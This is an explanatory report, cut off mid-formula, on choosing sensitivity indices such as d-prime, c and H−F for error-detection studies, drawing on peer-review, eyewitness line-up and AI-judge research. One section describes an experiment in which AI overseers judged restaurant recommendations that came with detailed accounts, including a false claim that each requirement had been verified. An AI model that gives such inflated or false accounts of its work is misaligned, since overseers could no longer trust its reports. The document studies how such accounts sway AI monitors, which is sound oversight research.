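# Choosing sensitivity indices for open-ended error detection: d-prime, A-prime, AUC and F1

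## What an error-detection study records

An error-detection study measures how well reviewers, who may be people or AI models, find mistakes in work such as a scientific paper, a computer program or an argument. Experimenters usually insert mistakes into sound work, give it to a reviewer, and compare the reviewer's complaints with the list of inserted mistakes. The number of matches depends on both how well the reviewer tells flawed work from sound work and how readily the reviewer complains. Signal detection theory, a framework for understanding decisions under uncertainty (Wixted, *Signal Detection Theory*, 2026), treats these as separate quantities. The distinction matters for AI because developers train and check language models using judgements from human reviewers and, increasingly, from models acting as judges, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*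 (2026).

Researchers often reduce the results to one number per reviewer. Four widely used measures are d-prime, A-prime, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and F1. They rest on different assumptions about how a reviewer arrives at a complaint, and they can rank the same reviewers differently.

### Planted errors and clean items

A planted error is a mistake that experimenters insert into otherwise sound work to see whether reviewers find it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 peer reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third.

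Recent studies also plant errors to test AI reviewers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 preprints from astrophysics and machine learning and graded them by severity. Among the mathematical errors, a flipped sign on a minor term counted as subtle, while an equation whose physical dimensions made no sense counted as blatant. Some of the errors in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) were mismatches between a figure and the text describing it, which a reviewer could catch only by looking at the figure. Experimenters can also create an error by deleting something. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, made 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering a clause and some by deleting one, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Seven of the 100 errors,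 all of them deletions, were not caught by any AI system.

Planting errors gives a study an answer key. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. Without such a key, they argue, the people scoring a review may struggle to verify its more obscure claims or to notice what it missed. But planted errors are somewhat artificial. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot, and more severe on average, than bugs that human raters had already caught in ordinary model output. Litvak says that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with the mistakes found naturally in psychology papers. Results on planted errors therefore apply to natural errors only as far as the two are alike.

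Experimenters plant errors to measure what a reviewer finds. To measure how often the reviewer reports errors that aren't there, they also need clean items, which are documents, programs or answers known to contain no planted error. A clean paper may still contain its authors' own mistakes, and a reviewer who points one out is right. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each reviewer an untouched copy of every paper, but then had to classify each complaint as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes a similar difficulty in radiology, where it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. Litvak used no clean items, so the study reports catch rates but no false-alarm rate.

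### The four outcomes of a yes/no trial

In the simplest kind of study, the reviewer gives one verdict per item. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 19 tasks in which an AI model audits an assistant's restaurant recommendation. In one of them, the customer wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three requirements or one that is too expensive, and the auditing model must accept or reject the recommendation. Because the experimenters wrote both versions, they know which verdict is right.

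Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this a yes/no task. The theory's standard vocabulary comes from experiments on hearing and vision, where a "signal" is a tone or a flash and "noise" is its absence. In error detection the signal is the error, so "yes" means "yes, something is wrong here". Two states of the item and two possible answers give four outcomes:

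| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| **Item contains an error** | Hit | Miss |
| **Item is clean** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two proportions summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags:

$$H = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags:

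$$F = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct rejections}}$$

The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F determine all four rates. The hit rate is also called the "catch rate" or "recall".

A study that records only verdicts can't check whether the reviewer rejected an item for the right reason. A model that rejects the overpriced restaurant for bad service when the service is fine still scores a hit. Chen and colleagues checked whether each rejection named the requirement that the restaurant actually broke, and 98% of the hits did.

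### When the reviewer writes freely

Most real reviewing produces a critique rather than the single response of a yes/no trial. A critique, such as a referee's report or a code review, is a free-form written review that can make any number of claims about what is wrong, including none. In the critiques that McAleese and colleagues studied, comments are attached to quoted passages of an answer, and their main critic model commented on about four passages per critique. Litvak counted every comment that the AI reviewers made on the ten psychology papers. The totals ranged from 125 for one commercial tool to 704 for a version of GPT-5.5, or roughly 12 to 70 comments per paper.

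The next step is to decide which of those comments count as catches. *ProReviewer* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, counts a catch when the review mentions the error among the paper's weaknesses. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each review and the list of planted errors to three AI judges from different companies, then took the majority verdict on each error. The result is close to a hit rate, but it is counted per planted error rather than per document, so a paper with four planted errors offers four chances of a hit.

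Comments that match no planted error are harder to classify. Some are false, some correctly identify a flaw that was already in the work, and some are nitpicks, which are true but too trivial to count as finding an error. McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also includes a false claim, while the other contains no mistakes but raises only two minor quibbles. A yes/no score would treat them as the same answer, since both report problems in a program that does contain a bug. McAleese and colleagues instead had raters score each critique separately for whether it caught the specified bug, whether it omitted any clear and severe issue, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

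The meaning of a false alarm changes as well. Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of a reviewer's comments on clean papers that the adjudication found clearly false. Their own system, Skepthical, made 106 comments on 15 clean astrophysics papers, and three of them (2.8%) were clearly false. F would instead be the share of the 15 papers that the system flagged. Skepthical averaged seven comments per paper, so a strict yes/no scorer might well have recorded a false alarm on nearly every paper.

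Medical imaging has an older version of this format, called the free-response study. The observer marks every place on an image that looks suspicious and rates each one. *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation* describes the resulting data as "an arbitrary number of mark-rating pairs per image". However, the theory behind d-prime was developed around the yes/no trial and is easiest to follow there.

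### Evidence and criterion

Signal detection theory explains H and F with a simple model of the reviewer. Each item gives the reviewer some impression of whether anything is wrong, and the model treats that impression as a single number, the strength of the evidence. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street trying to tell whether a person is approaching. The observer combines the sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into one quantity, which tends to be larger when somebody is there. A reviewer of scientific papers might combine a total that looks too high with a conclusion that seems to go beyond the data.

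The strength of the evidence for an error varies from item to item. Some planted errors are obvious and others are hard to notice, while an unusual but correct method in a clean document can look like a mistake. The evidence values for flawed and clean items therefore form two overlapping distributions, with the clean items lower on average. The reviewer handles the overlap by adopting a criterion, the strength of evidence required before reporting an error, and answers "yes" above it and "no" below it. A reviewer with a low criterion is called lenient because weak evidence is enough to report an error, even though in ordinary speech a lenient referee is one who lets things pass. A reviewer with a high criterion is called strict.

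Occasionally the experimenter can observe both the evidence and the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the criterion. In most tasks, though, only the person judging can observe the evidence, so the experimenter has to work backwards from H and F.

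In a worked case from Stanislaw and Todorov, the evidence from clean items follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evidence from flawed items follows the same curve shifted up to a mean of 2. A reviewer with a criterion of 0.5 will flag 93% of the flawed items and 31% of the clean ones. Raising the criterion to 1.5 lowers those shares to 69% and 7%, but it doesn't change how well the reviewer can tell flawed items from clean ones.

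Sensitivity, which stayed fixed in that example, is how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, regardless of how readily they report errors. In the model, sensitivity is higher when the two spreads of evidence overlap less. Changing the criterion always moves H and F in the same direction. To raise H and lower F together, a reviewer has to reduce the overlap, for example by learning more about the subject or rerunning the calculations.

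According to Landy, the best place for the criterion depends on how common signals are and how serious each kind of mistake is. For an airport baggage screener, missing a bomb would be a disaster, which favors a low criterion, but bombs are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, which favors a high one. Wording and presentation may also affect the criterion. For one of the five AI models that Chen and colleagues tested, attaching a longer account of the checks supposedly behind a recommendation raised the false-alarm rate from 58% to 96%. They interpret such changes as a shift in criterion. That seems plausible, although hit rates across the five models were already above 99%, which left almost no room to observe the rise in hits that should accompany a more lenient criterion.

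This report uses "sensitivity" only in the signal-detection sense and always calls the hit rate by that name. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, the probability that a test detects a disease in someone who has it, and "specificity" means the correct-rejection rate. Machine learning also uses "sensitivity" as a synonym for recall. A reviewer who flags every document has perfect sensitivity in that sense but no sensitivity in the signal-detection sense.

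### The ROC plane and three reviewers

A yes/no study gives each reviewer one value of H and one of F, which can be plotted as a point on a square graph with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. This graph is called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) plane. A reviewer who flags nothing is at the bottom left corner, where both rates are 0, and one who flags everything is at the top right, where both are 1. Perfect performance is at the top left corner. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, H equals F, so the reviewer flags clean work at the same rate as flawed work and is performing at chance.

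If a reviewer's sensitivity stays fixed while the criterion falls from very high to very low, the point moves from near the bottom left to near the top right. Its path is the ROC curve, which contains all the pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate possible at that level of sensitivity. With no sensitivity, the curve is the diagonal. As sensitivity increases, the curve bows further towards the top left corner.

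Take three invented reviewers, each of whom gives a yes/no verdict on the same 200 documents, 100 of them flawed and 100 clean.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 11 | 89 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Lenient | 89 | 11 | 40 | 60 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Careful | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

All three points lie well above the chance diagonal. Strict is near the left edge, a little over halfway up. Lenient is much higher but also much further right, and is the mirror image of Strict across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Careful is on that diagonal, closer to the top left corner than the other two, and makes the same number of mistakes on flawed documents as on clean ones.

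None of the three reviewers beats another on both hit rate and false-alarm rate. Careful catches 24 more flawed documents than Strict but raises 5 more false alarms, and Lenient catches 5 more than Careful but raises 24 more false alarms. One pair of rates is not enough to draw Strict's ROC curve, so we cannot tell whether Strict could match Careful's rates just by flagging documents more readily.

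## Why a catch rate alone cannot show who detects better

By catch rate, Lenient is the best of the three reviewers at 89%, followed by Careful at 84% and Strict at 60%. But a reviewer who flags all 200 documents without reading them scores 100%. One who flags 180 documents at random will catch about 90% of the flawed ones, which also beats all three.

These are extreme cases, but the same problem arises at every catch rate. Higher sensitivity and a lower criterion both raise H. A study with planted errors and no clean items measures only H, which is not enough to work out both sensitivity and criterion.

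For example, three reviewers can have the same 60% catch rate but differ in how well they detect errors. One also flags 60% of clean documents and is therefore guessing, Strict flags 11%, and an expert flags 1%. Planting ten times as many errors would measure the catch rate more precisely, but it wouldn't help tell these reviewers apart.

With false alarms included, the ranking changes. Under the simplest version of the model, in which the two bell curves of evidence have the same width, the distance between their centres is called d-prime, and it is 1.48 standard deviations for both Strict and Lenient. The whole 29-point gap between their catch rates comes from the criterion. Careful has a d-prime of 1.99, the highest of the three, despite catching fewer flawed documents than Lenient. (If the curves differed in width, Strict and Lenient might not be exactly equal.)

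In practice, this problem affects studies without clean items, such as Litvak's. Some AI reviewers in that study commented more than five times as often as others, and the catch rates can't show how much of a reviewer's success came from commenting more. McAleese and colleagues found that AI critics caught more bugs when they made more claims.

### Assumptions behind the simple corrections

Once a study includes clean items, researchers can combine H and F by simple arithmetic, commonly as percent correct, the difference H − F or the ratio H/F. Accounting for false alarms in these ways does not make the measures independent of the criterion.

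*Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) proposed a test for any index of this kind, which is to plot every pair of H and F that gives the index the same value. The plot shows the ROC curve a reviewer would have to follow for the index to stay constant when only the criterion changed. If real reviewers follow a differently shaped curve, the index will change whenever the criterion does, even though sensitivity has not.

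For the difference and the ratio, with the index fixed at k, the algebra takes one line each:

$$H - F = k \;\Rightarrow\; H = k + F \qquad\qquad \frac{H}{F} = k \;\Rightarrow\; H = kF$$

Percent correct also depends on prevalence, the share s of items that contain an error:

$$PC = sH + (1-s)(1-F) \;\Rightarrow\; H = \frac{PC - (1-s)(1-F)}{s}$$

All of these are straight lines. The line for H − F has a slope of 1, the line for H/F starts at the bottom left corner, and the line for percent correct has a slope of (1 − s)/s. When half the items are flawed, percent correct and H − F are the same index on different scales.

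On a straight-line ROC, a reviewer with Strict's H − F of 0.49 could catch 49% of flawed documents with no false alarms, or all of them with a false-alarm rate of 51%. Swets shows that this would happen if reviewers recognised some flawed items and some clean items with certainty and guessed about the rest. That may be reasonable for errors such as a wrong total, which a reviewer either recalculates or doesn't. But the ROC curves that Swets collected from perception, memory, weather forecasting, medical diagnosis and lie detection were bowed and ran from corner to corner. None of those tasks involved criticising a document, so applying the same pattern to error detection is a presumption, though a reasonable one.

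The next table shows what happens to the three indices if the curve is bowed. Every row has the same sensitivity, a d-prime of 1.48, and only the criterion differs. Each reviewer judges 100 flawed and 100 clean documents, and counts are rounded to whole documents.

| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | Percent correct | H − F | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 20 | 1 | 59.5% | 0.19 | 20.0 |
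| Strict | 60 | 11 | 74.5% | 0.49 | 5.5 |
| Midway | 77 | 23 | 77.0% | 0.54 | 3.3 |
| Lenient | 89 | 40 | 74.5% | 0.49 | 2.2 |

Percent correct and H − F give Strict and Lenient equal scores only because the two are mirror images of each other. The very strict reviewer discriminates just as well but scores far lower. The ratio is worse because it keeps rising as the reviewer grows stricter, and it even ranks Strict (5.5) above Careful (5.3).

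Percent correct also depends on prevalence. If a quarter of the items are flawed, a reviewer who flags 10% of the flawed items and 10% of the clean ones is performing at chance but gets 70% of the verdicts right. If half the items are flawed, a reviewer with the same false-alarm rate needs a hit rate of 50% to reach that score. John Finley used percent correct to evaluate tornado predictions in 1884, and G. K. Gilbert then pointed out that a forecaster who cannot discriminate can score very well when the event is rare.

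Swets would use indices based on a single pair of rates only when a very rough estimate is enough. These indices are least misleading when misses and false alarms are about equally frequent, as they are for Careful.

### The police line-up dispute

Eyewitness memory researchers long compared police line-ups by H/F, which they call the diagnosticity ratio. Here, a hit means identifying a guilty suspect, and a false alarm means identifying an innocent one. The witness sees all the photographs together in a simultaneous line-up and one at a time in a sequential line-up.

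In 2011 Nancy Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Gary Wells published a meta-analysis of 72 tests from 23 laboratories, with 13,143 participants acting as witnesses. The ratio of the correct identification rate to the false identification rate was 7.72 for sequential line-ups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. They concluded that an identification from a sequential line-up was 1.34 times as diagnostic of guilt as one from a simultaneous line-up. By 2013, 32% of police precincts in the United States were using the sequential method.

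But we would also expect a higher ratio if sequential line-ups just made witnesses more cautious. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *ROC analysis of eyewitness memory*, point out that when a procedure lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, it is hard to tell whether the procedure is better. They asked witnesses to a simulated crime how confident they were in their decisions, which let them plot several points on each ROC curve rather than one. The curves were bowed, and the simultaneous line-up performed better. By 2014, ROC studies with a total of 5,411 participants had found no advantage for sequential line-ups, and each had found some evidence that simultaneous line-ups were better.

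Defenders of the ratio accepted that sequential line-ups make witnesses stricter, but replied that the resulting identifications are still more likely to be correct, and that policymakers should decide whether they want stricter witnesses. I think the first point is right, because a court with a single identification does want to know how far to trust it. But it doesn't follow that sequential line-ups are the best way to get trustworthy identifications. According to *Policy Regarding the Sequential Lineup Is Not Informed by Probative Value* (2014), the ROC results indicate that sequential line-ups also make it harder for witnesses to tell innocent suspects from guilty ones. If so, police could get the same strictness by using simultaneous line-ups and disregarding hesitant identifications, and they would lose fewer correct ones.

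Researchers then disputed ROC analysis itself. Wixted and Mickes (2015), in *ROC analysis measures objective discriminability*, defend it, arguing that policymakers need to know which procedure better sorts the innocent from the guilty, whatever the theory of memory behind it. Wells, Smith and Smalarz (2015), in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, object that it treats picking a "filler", whom police know to be innocent, the same as picking nobody, although each can be evidence that the suspect is innocent. This objection also applies to written reviews, where a reviewer can complain about the wrong passage of a flawed paper, much as a witness can pick a filler.

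Later research has generally not supported the original claim that sequential line-ups make witnesses more accurate. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) reports that some laboratory studies found no advantage for simultaneous line-ups, but that every significant difference in discriminability has favoured them. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020) also found no simultaneous advantage in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, where they fitted detection models to an older body of studies, eight recent ones and a new experiment. It remains open whether simultaneous line-ups are better or the two formats are about equal.

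### Wrong conclusions that replicate

Psychologists who study reasoning made a similar mistake with H − F. In the standard experiment, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. They accept about 70% of invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, but only about 10% when it is unbelievable. H − F, the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, is larger for unbelievable conclusions. For about 30 years, researchers took this to mean that people reason more accurately when a conclusion is unbelievable, and they built theories to explain why.

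That reading holds only if the ROC curves are straight lines. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit plotted the curves in 2010 and found that they were bowed and consistent with equal accuracy for believable and unbelievable conclusions. People were more willing to call a conclusion "valid" if they already believed it.

Replication could not have exposed the mistake, because the pattern in the data was real and recurred each time. In 2008 Rotello, Michael Masson and Michael Verde showed that when two conditions differ only in criterion, a standard significance test on percent correct often finds a difference in accuracy, and does so more often as the sample grows. The test is working properly, since percent correct really does differ between the conditions, but it is a mistake to read that difference as one of sensitivity.

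The evidence is less settled for experiments on "shooter bias", in which participants decide quickly whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or a harmless object. White participants are more likely to shoot Black men than White men. Many of these studies tested differences between error rates, which again assumes that the ROC curve is a straight line. Of five studies that used signal detection measures, four found that race affected the criterion but not sensitivity, the ability to tell guns from other objects. The fifth found a difference in sensitivity. As of 2014, no one had published the ROC curves that might decide between these findings.

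In child welfare, the choice of index bears directly on policy. Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, treated California's child-protection system as a single detector, with a referral counting as a flag. They used a broad standard of maltreatment that includes children in danger of harm. By catch rate, the system did better for Black children, detecting 46% of those who were maltreated, compared with 26% for White children. By percent correct, it did worse for Black children, at 88% compared with 95%, because most children are not maltreated and the system referred 10% of the Black children who were not, compared with 3% of the White children who were not.

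Neither comparison reflects a difference in sensitivity, since d-prime was 1.18 for Black children and 1.19 for White children. The difference was in the criterion, measured by c, which was 0.70 for Black children and 1.24 for White children. c is zero when the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, positive for a strict detector and negative for a lenient one. Mumpower and McClelland calculate that if the system applied the stricter threshold it uses for White children to Black children as well, total errors among Black children would fall from 121 to 69 per 1,000. Percent correct would therefore rise, but the system would detect only 26% of maltreated Black children, down from 46%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed child against a needless referral.

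These figures are less certain than those from an experiment, where researchers plant the errors and know how many there are. Here, the true number of maltreated children comes from a national survey, and a referral that investigators could not substantiate counts as a false alarm even if the investigators were wrong. The two d-primes are also equal under the broader definition of maltreatment but not under a narrower one that requires demonstrable harm, where d-prime was 2.89 for Black children and 2.06 for White children.

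### AI overseers and detailed accounts

The same distinction matters when one AI model checks another. Chen and colleagues tested whether an impressive account of how an answer was reached would make an AI overseer miss errors. They gave five models the 19 restaurant tasks and varied the account that came with each recommendation. The models saw either no account, a concise list of four steps, or a detailed version that included a claim to have checked each of the customer's requirements. The last version added a specific claim to have re-examined the requirement that the incorrect recommendation violated.

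They also varied whether each customer review on screen was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Running every combination three times produced 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable. The results below are for the unlabelled half, pooled over the five models.

| Account | Accuracy | H | F | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 2.42 | −0.94 |
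| Concise | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false verification | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the account made the overseers more suspicious, since d-prime did not decline overall while c moved towards rejection. Over the whole experiment, each step up in detail multiplied the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct answer by 1.44. Someone who looked only at the catch rate would conclude that the account made no difference, while someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it made the overseers worse at their job.

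The averages do not show how much the models differed. Three open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) accounted for most of the rise in false alarms. The rates for the two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen3-Next had the steepest rise, and its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct answer and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a user could not screen out its false alarms by ignoring low-confidence rejections.

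Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third. Without labels, the overseer complained in around 60% of false alarms that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. With labels that complaint disappeared, but the three susceptible models still raised more false alarms as the account became more detailed. The benefit of labels looks to me more like a gain in sensitivity than a change of criterion, because false alarms fell while hits stayed near 100%, and labels gave the overseer information it had lacked.

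These data rule out a loss of sensitivity less firmly than the table suggests. Under the model, a rise in F with no change in H ordinarily indicates a fall in sensitivity. Here, the slight rise in H supports a criterion shift instead, as the miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero. Each row contains about 285 judgements of incorrect recommendations, so misses fell from about four to none. If those four misses had persisted, d-prime would have dropped to roughly 1.9 in the last two rows.

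A hit rate of exactly 100% also makes d-prime infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before calculating it. With the adjustment Chen and colleagues used, the result depends on sample size. Zero misses in 2,850 judgements instead of 285 would have given a d-prime of about 3.3 rather than 2.7. The data are compatible with constant sensitivity but can't establish it.

The hit rate was at its ceiling because the tasks were easy, with a review that exposed the error always on the screen. The experiment shows that a confident account doesn't make these models ignore contrary evidence in plain view. It doesn't show whether such an account would help conceal an error that takes work to find, which Chen and colleagues suggest testing with buried errors.

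### When a catch rate is enough

If false alarms did no harm, we could rely on the catch rate alone, but we would also need no reviewer, because the best policy would be to flag everything. People who say false alarms do no harm usually mean that they do less harm than misses, and then it matters how much less. In the unlabelled half of the restaurant experiment, moving from no account to a detailed one removed 7 misses per 1,000 items and added 105 false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

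The calculation assumes that half of the recommendations are wrong. If only 5% are wrong and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the break-even figure rises to about 285, because there are far more correct recommendations to reject and far fewer wrong ones to miss. False alarms that seem minor in a balanced experiment can therefore do most of the harm in actual use.

Catch rates are comparable when false-alarm rates are equal. If two reviewers have the same false-alarm rate (F), the one with the higher catch rate (H) lies directly above the other in the ROC plane, and so is on a higher curve as long as their curves don't cross. The same is true of a reviewer with both a higher H and a lower F. Neither ranking depends on the exact shape of the curves.

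But equality has to be measured, with clean items in every condition. Assigning reviewers to conditions at random doesn't guarantee it, because the treatment may shift the criterion. In the restaurant experiment, the models and the recommendations were identical across conditions, and false alarms still rose by 21 points. An instruction to "look carefully for mistakes" could easily raise false alarms among human reviewers too.

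Finding no significant difference in false alarms is also not enough to justify comparing catch rates alone. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 clean documents and flag 11. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their false-alarm rates is about nine points either way. If Strict relaxed the criterion enough to raise F by nine points, from 11% to 20%, the catch rate would rise from 60% to 74% with no change in sensitivity. A study that relies on catch rates therefore needs enough clean items to rule out a difference in F large enough to explain the difference in H.

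Experimenters can also fix the number of flags. If every reviewer must flag exactly 100 of the 200 documents, each additional hit means one fewer false alarm, so the catch rate alone is enough to rank the reviewers correctly.

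## D-prime and the equal-variance normal model

Most studies let reviewers flag as many documents as they like, so researchers need an index that combines H and F without being affected by the reviewer's criterion. D-prime does this if the evidence from clean items and the evidence from flawed items follow normal curves of equal width.

To derive it, put the mean of the clean curve at 0 and use its standard deviation as the unit of measurement. The flawed curve has the same width and a mean of d′. The reviewer flags every item whose evidence exceeds a criterion k. Let Φ(x) be the share of a normal curve that lies below a point x standard deviations from its mean, and let z be the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99. F and H are the shares of the two curves that lie above k:

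$$F = \Phi(-k) \qquad\qquad H = \Phi(d' - k)$$

Applying z to both sides gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes the criterion:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Adding them instead gives d′ − 2k, which leads to the measure of the criterion, c. The two curves cross halfway between their means, at d′/2, and c is the distance from that neutral point to the actual criterion:

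$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

In Excel, the function NORMSINV performs the z step. For the three reviewers, the results are:

| Reviewer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −1.23 | 1.48 | +0.49 |
| Lenient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.23 | −0.25 | 1.48 | −0.49 |
| Careful | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0 |

Strict flags a document only if its evidence is at least 1.23 standard deviations above that of the average clean document, while Lenient flags one at 0.25 or more. For both, the average flawed document's evidence is 1.48 standard deviations above that of the average clean document.

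A d-prime of 0 means chance performance. A reviewer with a neutral criterion judges 69% of items correctly at a d-prime of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. Negative values can come from sampling error, or from a reviewer who mixes up the two answers.

Many older studies report β instead of c. β is the height of the flawed curve at the criterion divided by the height of the clean curve there. For Strict it is 2.1, so a document that is only just flagged is about twice as likely to be flawed as clean, if the study has equal numbers of each. As Stanislaw and Todorov note, β has the drawback of changing with sensitivity. If Strict's d-prime doubled while c stayed at 0.49, β would rise to 4.2.

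### Perfect scores and small samples

The perfect hit rates in the restaurant experiment made d-prime infinite because z(1) is infinite. A false-alarm rate of 0 has the same effect, since z(0) is minus infinity. In most cases the reviewer isn't really perfect, and a longer test would have turned up a mistake. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials:

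$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{flawed items} + 1} \qquad\qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{clean items} + 1}$$

Advocates of the log-linear correction recommend applying it to every reviewer, even if none has a perfect score. With 100 documents of each kind, it makes little difference, lowering Strict's d-prime from 1.48 to 1.46. With few documents, it limits how high a reviewer can score. Someone who catches all of 16 flawed documents gets the maximum corrected hit rate of 16.5/17, or 0.971.

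| Items of each kind | Highest corrected H | Highest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.944 | 3.19 |
| 16 | 0.971 | 3.78 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 4.67 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 5.16 |

The ceiling also hides differences between good reviewers. Suppose one reviewer would catch 99% of flawed documents in the long run and another 99.9%, with the same false-alarm rate. Their true d-primes differ by 0.76. But on a test with 16 flawed documents, the first has an 85% chance of catching them all and the second a 98% chance, so they will usually get the same score.

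Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, measured the size of the error by simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d-prime, criterion and number of trials. He compared the log-linear correction with a common alternative, the 1/(2N) rule, which changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d-prime, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With a true d-prime of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 3.12 under the 1/(2N) rule and 2.98 under the log-linear correction.

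Both corrections are least accurate when the criterion is extreme. For a reviewer with a true d-prime of 1 who flags 95% of clean items, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d-prime of 0.56 over 100 trials and 0.95 over 400. A change of criterion can therefore look like a change in d-prime, even when the two curves are normal and equally wide, because one condition has more perfect scores than the other.

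No correction can recover information that the test didn't collect, so if many reviewers have perfect scores, it is better to plant subtler errors or use more documents than to look for a better formula. Hautus also recommends collecting ratings instead of yes/no verdicts, because experimenters can then merge neighbouring categories until no rate is 0 or 1. Another option is to pool several reviewers' counts before calculating the rates, but this makes sense only if the reviewers have similar sensitivity and similar criteria.

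### Curves of different widths

The equal-variance assumption is harder to defend, because planted errors vary in how conspicuous they are. If each error adds some evidence to what the document would have produced without it, and the amount added varies independently of the document, then the distribution for flawed documents must be wider than the one for clean documents.

Let the flawed curve have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and keep the clean curve as before. Then z(F) is still −k, but z(H) becomes (μ − k)/σ. Writing s for 1/σ and substituting for k gives

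$$z(H) = s\mu + s \cdot z(F)$$

A z-ROC plots the z-scores of a reviewer's hit rates against those of the false-alarm rates at several criteria. Under the normal model, it is a straight line whose slope s is the standard deviation of the clean curve divided by that of the flawed curve. The slope is 1 when the curves are equally wide and below 1 when the flawed curve is wider.

One pair of rates isn't enough to test the assumption, because a line of any slope can pass through a single point. Two points are enough to calculate a slope. If Strict and Lenient were one person working under two sets of instructions, the slope would be (1.23 − 0.25)/(−0.25 + 1.23), which is 1. Checking whether the line is straight takes at least three points, which researchers usually get by asking for confidence ratings.

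Now take a reviewer for whom s is 0.6, so that the flawed curve is 1.67 times as wide as the clean one, with its mean at 1.5. Only the criterion changes from row to row:

| Criterion k | F | H | z(F) | z(H) | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.001 | 0.18 | −3.00 | −0.90 | 2.10 | 1.09 |
| 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.77 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
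| −1.00 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.09 |

Between the second row and the third, the reviewer becomes more willing to complain but can still tell flawed documents from clean ones as well as before. Even so, d-prime falls from 1.50 to 1.00, and an analyst would conclude that the reviewer had lost a third of their sensitivity. In general, raising the criterion by one standard deviation of the clean curve adds 1 − s to d-prime. When s is below 1, d-prime is therefore higher for a strict reviewer than for a lenient one who can tell the documents apart equally well.

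The last column is d_a (read "d-sub-a"), which allows for the difference in width. It is the distance between the two means divided by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations, a kind of average width. In terms of the observed rates,

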